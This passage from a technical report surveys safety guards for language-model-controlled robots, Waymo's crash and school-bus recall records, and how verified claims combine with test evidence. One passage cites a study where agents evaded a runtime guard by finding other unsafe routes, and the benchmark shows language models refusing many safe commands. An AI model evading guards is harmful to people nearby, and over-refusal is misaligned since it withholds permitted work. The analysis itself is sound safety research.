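The researchers tested the chip on simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. One set of rules covered the order of visiting rooms, and the other covered handling objects as well.

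| Method | Runs that obeyed the rules (rooms / objects) | Tasks completed (rooms / objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-worded rules in the prompt | 54% / 62% | 100% / 96% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 84% / 94% | 76% / 88% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 100% / 100% | 98% / 98% |

A physical Spot robot dog given up to ten rules again obeyed them in every run when it used the chip with checked formulas, compared with 34% of runs when the rules were only in the prompt. It completed 98% of tasks with either method.

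The perfect scores follow almost directly from the assumptions. The chip requires exact information about which statements are true and what each action will do, and in the household tests the simulator supplied the location of everything. The scores with unchecked formulas are more informative because they show how much protection is lost through translation errors. Newer language models would probably translate the rules better, and also follow them better without a chip.

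### Refusing a command before planning starts

The Safety Chip enforces only the rules someone has given it. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which looks for hazards in the command itself. A language model lists possible hazards based on the command, the scene and information about the user. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template written by people, then uses fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or defer it to a person. For example, it rejects a command to throw a knife at someone, and it may ask what is in a bottle before delivering it.

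An authorised command gets a task contract with three kinds of conditions: some must hold throughout the task, some must hold before particular actions, and some make the robot halt. SafeGate checks the plan against the contract and then monitors it before and after every action.

On a benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate accepted 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones. SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check plans against rules, accepted many unsafe commands. When language models were asked to judge the commands directly, they accepted no unsafe ones but held back many safe ones.

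| Method | Safe commands accepted (of 83) | Unsafe commands accepted (of 100) | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate with GPT-4o | 77 | 0 | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 43 | 0 | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 10 | 0 | 71.7% |
| SELP | 71 | 26 | cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | cannot defer |

SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands, which is consistent with a true acceptance rate of up to 3% for commands like those in the benchmark. It should have asked for more information when a command was ambiguous, but it decided more than 70% of these cases without asking (last column).

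The benchmark tested only the decision to accept a command. Obi and colleagues also ran the contracts and the monitor on a physical robot, but they report no success or violation rates. SafeGate's fixed rules can be verified, but they act on a list of hazards from a language model. If the list leaves out a hazard, the contract contains no condition to prevent it.

### Checking a program as the map fills in

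A harmless command can still lead to a program that drives the robot into a table. Checks done before the program runs cannot rule this out if the robot has not yet seen the room. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with VeBot, which checks each part of a program shortly before the robot carries it out.

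The language model writes programs in a small language with commands such as `forward 3` and `grasp "cup"`. After checking the grammar, VeBot compares each command with the current map. The path must be free of obstacles, and an object must be within the arm's reach before the robot tries to grasp it. If a destination lies in an unmapped area, the robot goes to the nearest reachable point on the known map, scans its surroundings and continues the check. If a command would cause a collision, VeBot sends the language model a description of the problem and requests a correction.

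VeBot succeeded on more than 88% of 35 simulated tasks with each of five language models, while the other methods stayed below 60%. On 15 tasks in a real room, its success rate was 80% with the smallest model and 93% with GPT-4o. Code as Policies succeeded on 20–40% of them, but it had only one attempt at each task, whereas VeBot could correct its program up to five times. With only 15 tasks, the 93% result has an exact 95% confidence interval from 68% to almost 100%.

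VeBot's check is valid only while the map is accurate. If someone walks into the room after VeBot has approved `forward 3`, the approval is out of date. Nie and colleagues leave it to future work to recheck plans after unexpected changes, so a robot among people would also need a safety check that keeps running as it moves.

### Starting only where a policy is known to work

Another approach is to refuse to start a learned policy in situations where it may not work. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) proposes an "execution guarantee" for policies that learn from camera recordings of demonstrations. The guarantee is that the policy will achieve its highest possible success rate if it starts inside a certain region.

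A robot position belongs to the region if the camera can see the target and the view resembles those in the demonstrations. To judge the resemblance, the method generates the image the camera would record from each position and measures how far the policy's internal representation of that image is from its representations of the demonstration images. A filter corrects the policy's commands to keep the robot inside the region.

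The mathematics supports only part of the guarantee. According to a theorem from 1942, a robot stays inside a region if, at every point on the edge, its motion points inwards or along the edge. Ahmed and colleagues use this to argue that a robot that can move freely in any direction can be kept inside. They infer from the familiar camera views, without proof, that the policy succeeds there. The inequality in the paper's filter formula is reversed, which would let the robot leave. This is probably a misprint, since the condition is correct elsewhere in the paper.

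The success rate itself is a statistical estimate from trials. A physical arm sorting sweets succeeded in 82–87% of runs with the filter and 50–70% without it. The largest tests had 50 runs, and 43 successes in 50 would give an exact 95% interval of 73–94%. The filter is clearly useful, but "guaranteed" success here means roughly the best rate observed in tests, at which the arm still failed in more than one run in ten.

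### The price of stepping in

A guard that runs 20 times a second makes 72,000 checks an hour. If one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, the robot stops needlessly about seven times an hour. Requiring two alarms in a row would prevent many of these stops, but it would delay every necessary stop by 0.05 seconds, during which the delivery robot travels 7.5 centimetres.

Defenders of cautious guards can reply that losing seconds to a needless stop is better than risking a fatal collision. Better information can also reduce needless stops. *Perception Simplex* (2022), the system that Bansal and colleagues extend, abandons the trip when the learned detector misses an obstacle and there is a risk of collision. In one simulated run, it stopped for an obstacle in the next lane and did not move again. The extended version used the lane detector, eased off the accelerator and completed the route.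 However, if the lane detector is also wrong, the extended version may ignore an obstacle for which the original would have braked.

Lunardi and colleagues measured a similar trade-off with a simulated robot arm. A controller that always planned to come to rest within its planning horizon never failed in 400 runs, but its penalty score, which combines distance from the target and control effort, was more than 30% above the lowest achievable. With a large safety margin, the best controller that used a learned safe set failed in under 2% of runs, and its score was about 18% above the lowest achievable.

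Refusals can be less disruptive than they seem. Of the six safe commands that SafeGate did not accept, it deferred four to a person and rejected only two. Deferring is acceptable if someone is there to answer, but a robot working alone at night may be unable to continue.

Stopping when in doubt is hardest to justify where stopping is dangerous, such as in the middle of a road. The delivery robot takes four seconds to cross a 6-metre road at 1.5 metres per second, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 56 metres in that time. The robot therefore has to check at least 56 metres along the road before it starts to cross, and once it is on the road, the safest action is usually to keep going. A guard that can only brake is unsuitable here. SafeGate's monitor is also unsuitable, because after it halts the robot it rejects every later action, including one that would take the robot off the road.

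A developer can instead use a backup controller that completes the crossing, much as the backup in Jäger and colleagues' study keeps the robot moving along its path. The guard then has to confirm that the backup can finish the crossing before the robot leaves the kerb. If a pedestrian steps in front of the robot halfway across while a car approaches, there may be no safe action left, and then no guard can guarantee safety. The developer can reduce this risk by allowing crossings only at traffic lights, but still has to decide in advance what the robot should do if no safe action remains.

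## Records from robots in service

A robot in service meets situations as often as they really occur, so nobody has to decide in advance when a child will appear or how the child will behave. In January 2026, a driverless taxi hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The taxi company reported minor injuries.

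Robots in service also cover far more distance than robots in trials can, so some rare events happen often enough to count. But developers lose control over the conditions. The software changes while the records accumulate, and the records omit events that nobody notices or reports.

### 271 million miles without a driver

The largest public record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes its cars have had, whoever was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

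| Crashes with | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

These counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes, and the intervals treat the human figures as exact.

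The human figures come from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have higher crash rates. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, the rate is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The second rate is the right one to compare with a single company's fleet.

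NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

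The reduction depends heavily on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was proportionally much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169. These crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes and can include cases where another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

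Results for single cities can look more impressive than they are. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, but over the distance its cars drove there, human drivers would have had only about two such crashes on average, and none about 15% of the time.

Deaths are still too rare to compare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would mean three to four over Waymo's total distance. The US rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide. A fleet with the same rate would still have a 2–5% chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately.

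### A second count of the crashes

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, read the crash reports that driverless-car companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

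The study found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction in all police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's current figure for San Francisco, a 90% reduction, doesn't contradict the study's result because it covers injury crashes over a longer period.

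Both comparisons rely on crash reports and mileage supplied by Waymo. Insurance claims provide a partly separate check, because claimants have a reason to come forward. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, property damage claims were 88% lower than those for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower.

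The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that the comparison is meant to show the effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Swiss Re's comparison with the newest human-driven cars still found reductions of 86% and 90%, but it doesn't exclude drunk drivers either.

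Another objection is that driverless taxis are sometimes empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as crashes that caused an injury. This is a good reply, though it doesn't show exactly how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats.

### Passing stopped school buses

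These figures don't include cases where a car breaks a traffic rule without hitting anything. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a feature to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, when the car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and moved it on. The feature had caused no known problem of this kind before the change, so testing it alone with the old predictions could have missed the fault.

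On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case of one of its vehicles driving around a stopped school bus. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The Austin school district had its own evidence from cameras on its buses, and had documented 19 violations by late November, according to an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

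Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed software that made its cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault. In its report, the company mentions "successful validation" of the fix but does not describe the tests. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) adds that Waymo believed its cars now performed better around school buses than human drivers.

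The school district disagreed. School Transportation News quotes a memo of 20 November that lists five violations since Waymo's letter of 5 November. These violations are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it for most of that period. In early December, the district provided seven buses for tests with two Waymo cars.

In January 2026, a Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had waited as the new software required, so testing the software without the remote assistant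 would not have revealed this failure.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix did not end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix was probably longer and had more cars on the road.

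To find out whether the fix worked, a developer would compare the number of violations per stopped school bus the cars met before and after it. The public cannot do this because NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. The article quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

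Waymo has defended itself with its crash record. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety engineer Koopman quotes the company's statement to an Austin television station that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That figure is relevant to whether the cars make streets safer overall, but it is little evidence about how safe they are around children getting off a bus, because such situations account for a tiny part of the miles behind it.

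### After a software update

An Austin school official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas the Waymos "were not learning". Cars with the same software can all repeat the same mistake until the company changes that software. An update can correct the whole fleet within days, or give every car a new fault.

Waymo's comparison combines all its software releases, so a less safe release may barely change the overall crash rate. Waymo's cars drove roughly 16 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes in June, the combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles. Counted separately, June would have about 21 injury crashes instead of 11, which would be a clear warning.

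Waymo replies that splitting the record leaves too few miles in each part. This is a bigger problem for fatal crashes than for serious-injury crashes. If the whole fleet ran one release, about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash would show, at 95% confidence, that its rate of such crashes was below the human rate. The fleet drives that far in less than a month. For fatal crashes, the same calculation requires at least 210 million miles, which would take more than a year, and Waymo will probably have replaced the release by then.

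To use the old release's record as evidence for the new one, a developer has to show that the update doesn't make the relevant behaviour worse. The school-bus fault came from a change to prediction, not to the rules about buses, so a list of changed files isn't enough. The developer can run both releases through simulated versions of past encounters, including rare ones, and examine every case where they act differently. The developer can then install the new release on part of the fleet and keep the old one on the other cars. If both groups drive in the same cities during the same weeks, differences in weather and traffic mostly cancel out.

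Insurers sometimes use a method called credibility weighting to combine an old record with a new one. If the old rate is 0.67 and the new release's is 1.0, weighting them equally gives an estimate of about 0.84. How much weight the old record deserves depends on both the mileage and how much the software has changed.

Some robots run a new program, written by a language model, for each task. Ten thousand deliveries with one program provide little direct evidence about the next program. They are more useful as evidence about the parts of the robot that both programs use, such as the pedestrian detector and the brakes, if the new program uses them in similar situations.

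### New roads and new weather

Waymo's results vary between cities, although the technology is broadly the same. The reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers is 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco, partly because human drivers crash far more often there. These figures don't show what the reduction would be in a new city. None of the current cities has much snow, so the record provides no direct evidence about driving in it. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are also concerned that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

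Two recalls in 2026 concerned unusual road conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that could slow for a flooded lane on a faster road but fail to stop. NHTSA published the other recall because cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. The comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it could not have revealed the second fault.

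For both faults, Waymo restricted where or when the cars could drive while it worked on a permanent fix. A restriction needs less evidence than a software fix. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a freeway construction zone, whatever its software does. Avoiding floods is harder because the company has to know where the water is.

### Robots without published mileage

US rules require driverless-car companies to report crashes but not miles driven. The insurance institute's researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, some of which may have had a safety driver. Without the mileage, nobody can compute either company's crash rate from these counts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the share of crashes of each type. This works for every company that files reports, but a company with a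 small share of intersection crashes could still have more of them per mile than human drivers.

An incident rate based on the wrong mileage can be more misleading than no rate at all. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million driverless miles, but the incidents include near misses and come from several places, while the miles come only from California. The paper warns against comparing this figure directly with the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles.

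For warehouse and factory robots, injuries per hour that people spend near the robot is usually a more useful rate than injuries per mile, since an arm behind a fence can run all day without anyone in reach. US employers have to report work-related deaths, amputations and hospital admissions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Researchers can use those reports to count severe injuries involving robots, but can't calculate a rate because the reports don't give the hours people spent near them.

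Home robots and humanoids need a similar measure, such as injuries per hour of use near people. The number sold is a poor substitute because some robots work every day and others stay in a cupboard or a laboratory. Injuries at home also go unrecorded unless someone reports them. Readers cannot calculate an injury rate from a manufacturer's statement that its robots have hurt nobody until it publishes both injuries and hours of use near people.

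Injury rates for pavement delivery robots should be calculated per pedestrian encountered. Suppose one operator reports 5 injuries among the 100,000 pedestrians its robots met in a year, and another reports 20 among 2 million. The first operator has five times the injury rate, although it reported fewer injuries.

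## What a developer can claim from partial coverage

The model checker examined only the order of the control program's function calls, not the detector, the motion controller or the brakes. The company that sells the delivery robot could still truthfully advertise the program as formally verified, but many readers would take this to mean that the robot won't drive into them.

### Four questions about a verified robot

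Verification coverage means the components, behaviours, properties and operating conditions to which a check applies. For the delivery program, it looks like this:

| Question | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Which components? | the order of function calls in the program | the detector, the motion controller, the brakes |
| Which behaviours? | runs of any length, with any sequence of detector readings | the robot's movement between function calls |
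| Which properties? | no drive command one step after a "pedestrian" reading | avoiding walls, keeping cycle lanes clear, delivering the parcel |
| Which operating conditions? | all, because the model contains no light, weather or ground | how dusk affects the detector and ice affects the brakes |

A single coverage percentage can fail to show most of what a check leaves out. The check covers every line of the delivery program, so its line coverage is 100%, but the robot can still drive into someone in a dark coat.

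Coverage of single actions can also differ greatly from coverage of whole tasks. Dantas and colleagues reviewed language-model agents and found that runtime monitors give guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. They cite a study in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one study, and its agents were not robots, but a robot that plans its own actions could get around a guard in the same way.

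The advertisement would be more informative if it covered all four questions: "Whatever the detector reports, version 3 of the delivery program never issues a drive command one step after a 'pedestrian' reading." Readers could then see that their safety also depends on the detector.

### The combining rule

A proof about the program and a test of the detector can support a joint claim about the robot. Let H be the event that the robot drives at a pedestrian during an encounter, and let A mean that all the proof's assumptions hold during that encounter. The assumptions either hold or fail, so

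P(H) = P(H and not A) + P(H and A)

Encounters in which the assumptions fail and the robot drives at someone cannot be more common than encounters in which the assumptions fail. Therefore

P(H) ≤ P(not A) + P(H and A)

The chance of harm is at most the chance that the assumptions fail plus the chance that they hold and harm occurs anyway. If the proof rules out harm whenever its assumptions hold, the second term is zero, and the developer has to measure how often the assumptions fail. If a guard only makes harm less likely, the developer has to measure both terms.

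A proof usually has several assumptions. The chance that at least one fails is no greater than the sum of their separate chances of failing, even if the failures are related, as when a wet evening affects both the camera and the brakes. By contrast, multiplying two sensors' miss rates to get the chance that both miss is valid only if their errors are independent.

"Harm" here means whatever the specification forbids. If the specification is wrong, the rule limits the chance of the wrong event.

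### Three thousand encounters without a miss

For the delivery robot, the main assumption is that the detector reports every pedestrian while the robot still has room to stop. If the detector misses no one in 3,000 independent test encounters, then by the zero-failure formula its miss rate is at most 0.1%, at 95% confidence. If the brakes and the computer always behave as the proof assumes, the chance that the robot drives at a pedestrian is also at most 0.1% per encounter.

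If the robot meets 200 pedestrians a day, an upper limit of one miss per 1,000 pedestrians means the evidence does not rule out a miss every five days. The true rate may be much lower, and some people will step out of the way.

The developer can claim:

> In encounters like those tested, this version of the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000, with 95% confidence. The program never issues a drive command one step after the detector reports a pedestrian. If the brakes and the computer work as specified, the robot drives at a pedestrian in at most 1 encounter in 1,000.

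The developer cannot claim that "the robot is formally verified to stop for pedestrians", because the proof does not cover the detector or the brakes. The evidence also does not support the claim that "the robot can work for a month without missing anyone". If the detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians, it has about a 0.25% chance of detecting everyone in a month's 6,000 encounters. To show that one robot misses at most one person a year, the developer would need about 219,000 encounters without a miss, which would take that robot three years.

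The brakes need evidence too, so suppose another team tests them in 3,000 separate stops and finds no failure. If the detector and the brakes each have a 95% limit, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 10%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the developer can calculate each limit at 97.5%, which gives 0.123% for the detector and the same for the brakes. Added together, these limits allow a failure in about 0.25% of encounters, or one every two days. If the testers had checked the detector and brakes together in the same 3,000 encounters and found no failure of either, the limit would have stayed at 0.1%.

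The testers also need a reliable way to know when the detector has missed someone. *No Free Checker*, a 2026 review of about 150 methods of judging robot controllers, found that the easier a judgement is to obtain, the less credible it tends to be. A second neural network could label every encounter with little effort, but it might miss the same people in dark coats that the detector misses.

### What the proof adds to the trials

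If the robot completes 3,000 full test encounters without driving at anyone, those trials support the 0.1% limit on their own. For one program that never changes, the proof doesn't reduce the number of encounters needed.

The proof becomes more useful when a language model writes a new program for every task, because the developer can model-check each program and reuse the detector's test results instead of running another 3,000 encounters. This works as long as the robot still meets people at similar speeds and distances and in similar light. A program that drives the robot twice as fast needs new detector tests, because the robot has to notice people from further away.

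Testing the detector separately is also safer. Staff can push the robot past pedestrians with its camera on and its motors off, so nobody is hurt if the detector misses someone.

### Targets for failures per hour

Functional safety engineering deals with control systems that people rely on to prevent injury, such as an emergency stop. The international standard IEC 61508 defines safety integrity levels (SILs) for these systems. For systems in frequent use, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists the range for SIL 2 as one failure per 10 million hours to one per 1 million hours.

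If failures occur at a constant rate r per hour, the zero-failure formula becomes T ≈ 3/r, where T is the number of failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence. A developer relying on operating hours alone needs about 30 million of them without a dangerous failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 10 million per hour. Running day and night, one robot would take about 3,400 years and a thousand robots would take nearly three and a half years. During that time, the developer could not make any software update that might change the rate.

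Engineers usually meet such targets by calculation instead. They estimate how often each part of a safety function fails, allowing for faults that the system detects in time. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains that they add the rates along the chain and that the total must stay below the limit. The combining rule uses the same addition. The calculation is practical for relays and brakes because manufacturers can collect failure data from many copies of the same part.

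The standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, uses these levels. According to ANSI, the US standards institute, the 2025 edition clarifies the functional-safety requirements, divides robots into two classes and adds cybersecurity requirements. Descriptions of the new minimum level differ. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, reports that the standard has largely replaced its blanket requirement with a level for each safety function. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* lists three alternative minimum levels, including SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures per 10 million hours. Demonstrating that rate through operation alone would take about 6.8 million hours without a dangerous failure.

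ISO's *Robotics* (2025) does not cover the delivery robot, because it excludes service robots in places open to the public, but the comparison is still useful. If the robot works ten hours a day, it meets 20 pedestrians an hour, and a miss rate of 0.1% means 0.02 misses an hour, about 45,000 times the limit in KEBA's list.

The two figures measure different things. The hourly figure mainly covers hardware breakdowns, so it can leave out a detector that misses a person in a dark coat, since that detector may be working exactly as designed. A developer who quotes only the hourly figure omits what may be the robot's most common dangerous error.

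### Safety cases and aviation's credit for proofs

A safety case can present different kinds of evidence together. It starts with a main claim, such as "in daylight, the robot drives at a pedestrian in at most 1 encounter in 1,000", and divides it into smaller claims that each need evidence.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The program never drives one step after a "pedestrian" reading | model checking | an error in the checker or in the translation of the program |
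| The detector reports people in time | 3,000 encounters | new surroundings or a new detector |
| The robot stops within 1.5 metres | braking tests | worn brakes or an icy pavement |
| These claims cover every way the robot could drive at someone | a search for hazards, and incident records | a hazard nobody thought of |

The last row is the hardest to support. A safety case with good evidence for the other three rows can still fail if it omits a remote operator's ability to override the program.

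In civil aviation, DO-333, the formal methods supplement to the software standard DO-178C, lets developers use proofs for some checks they would otherwise do by testing. The method must be sound, and the developers must justify the assumptions behind each analysis. They still have to test the software on the flight computer, because a proof about source code does not establish how the finished program interacts with the hardware. A robot developer could likewise use model checking instead of tests to check the order of function calls, while still testing the cameras and brakes.

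### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*. Mahler's *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024) explains that robots will generally count as machinery unless an exclusion applies, such as the one for certain vehicles. Manufacturers who follow the officially recognised "harmonised" standards are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

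The adopted text (Council of the EU, 2023) requires manufacturers to estimate the severity and probability of possible injuries. They must consider intended use, foreseeable misuse and foreseeable abnormal situations. A manufacturer therefore cannot leave a running child out of the risk assessment by declaring that the delivery robot is only for pavements where people walk.

Under one requirement, a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" that is designed to operate with some autonomy must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". This resembles a safety property, so a developer could write the part about space as G(inside permitted area) and prove it for a model of the robot's motion. Under the combining rule, the developer would then measure how often the robot's position estimate is off by more than the proof allows.

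Safety components whose self-evolving behaviour relies on machine learning also need assessment by an outside body. A pedestrian detector that keeps learning after sale would clearly fit this description if the robot relied on it for safety. A detector with fixed weights is a less clear case. The developer might avoid the question by using a conventional laser scanner for the safety function, but would then need evidence that the scanner detects people in time.

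A July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, removes machinery from the part of the AI Act that would have applied the Act's high-risk requirements to it directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' safeguards unsettled. They imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record to help the driver find out why. The amendment sets the same 2028 date for AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices, so machinery is not behind them. But the AI requirements for machinery have yet to be written, so it is reasonable to complain about the uncertainty.

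The Machinery Regulation already addresses part of the forklift example. Software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines must be able to record data about their safety decisions, and manufacturers must keep the data for a year. However, the data is meant to show a national authority that the machine complies, and this provision doesn't give the driver a right to see it.

### Can anyone model the street well enough?

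Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than the order of function calls. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model, which describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier would prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the delivery robot, the model would have to include pedestrians, brakes and pavements.

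Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that formal verification will not give strong guarantees about the physical world. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but describes them as "challenging to construct".

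The combining rule does not require an exact model, so advocates are right that an incomplete one can support a useful guarantee. The proof about stopping distance, for example, assumed only a minimum braking rate and did not need a full description of the floor. A developer can test that assumption with a few thousand stops and put an upper bound on how often it fails.

The critics' objection is stronger when the permitted failure rate is very low. If a developer's only evidence for the assumptions is operation without failures, showing that they fail less than once in 10 million hours takes 30 million hours, the same as it would without a proof.

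Manufacturers can reduce that burden by pooling data on brakes used in many products and by having the robot check some assumptions as it drives. If the robot measures how quickly its wheels slow down and reduces its speed on slippery ground, only the changes in grip it fails to detect in time count towards the chance of harm. These methods work better for brakes than for recognising people, because a detector that misses someone usually gives no sign of the error.

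More recent proposals would have robots learn their world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that software can also analyse formally, and cites work in which researchers measured how far a learned model's simplifications depart from the original system. The combining rule needs measurements of this kind. But they can go out of date if the agent keeps changing its model, so the developer would have to keep the model fixed between updates or repeat the measurements.

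Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models* that high predictive accuracy is not enough to ensure safety. Errors in what the system observes, remembers or carries out can also lead to unsafe decisions. Accuracy on recorded data can also hide a gap in the model, as it did with the wall missing from the cart model.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) concludes that no finite formal verifier can certify every rule-abiding case once the cases become complex enough. Some safe systems will therefore never get a proof from a given verifier. This limit does not increase the chance of harm for a system that already has a valid proof, and developers can often choose a simpler program or guard that the verifier can handle.

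Some of the disagreement could be settled by counting the runs that the model predicted would be safe but were unsafe. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) lists this count as a measure for testing defences. If a valid proof covers each of those predictions, every such run shows that at least one of the proof's assumptions failed. Suppose the delivery robot has 3 such runs in 10,000 independent encounters. The estimated rate is 0.03%, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.006% to 0.09%. That would be good evidence for a claim that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and strong evidence against a claim that it is 1 in a million.
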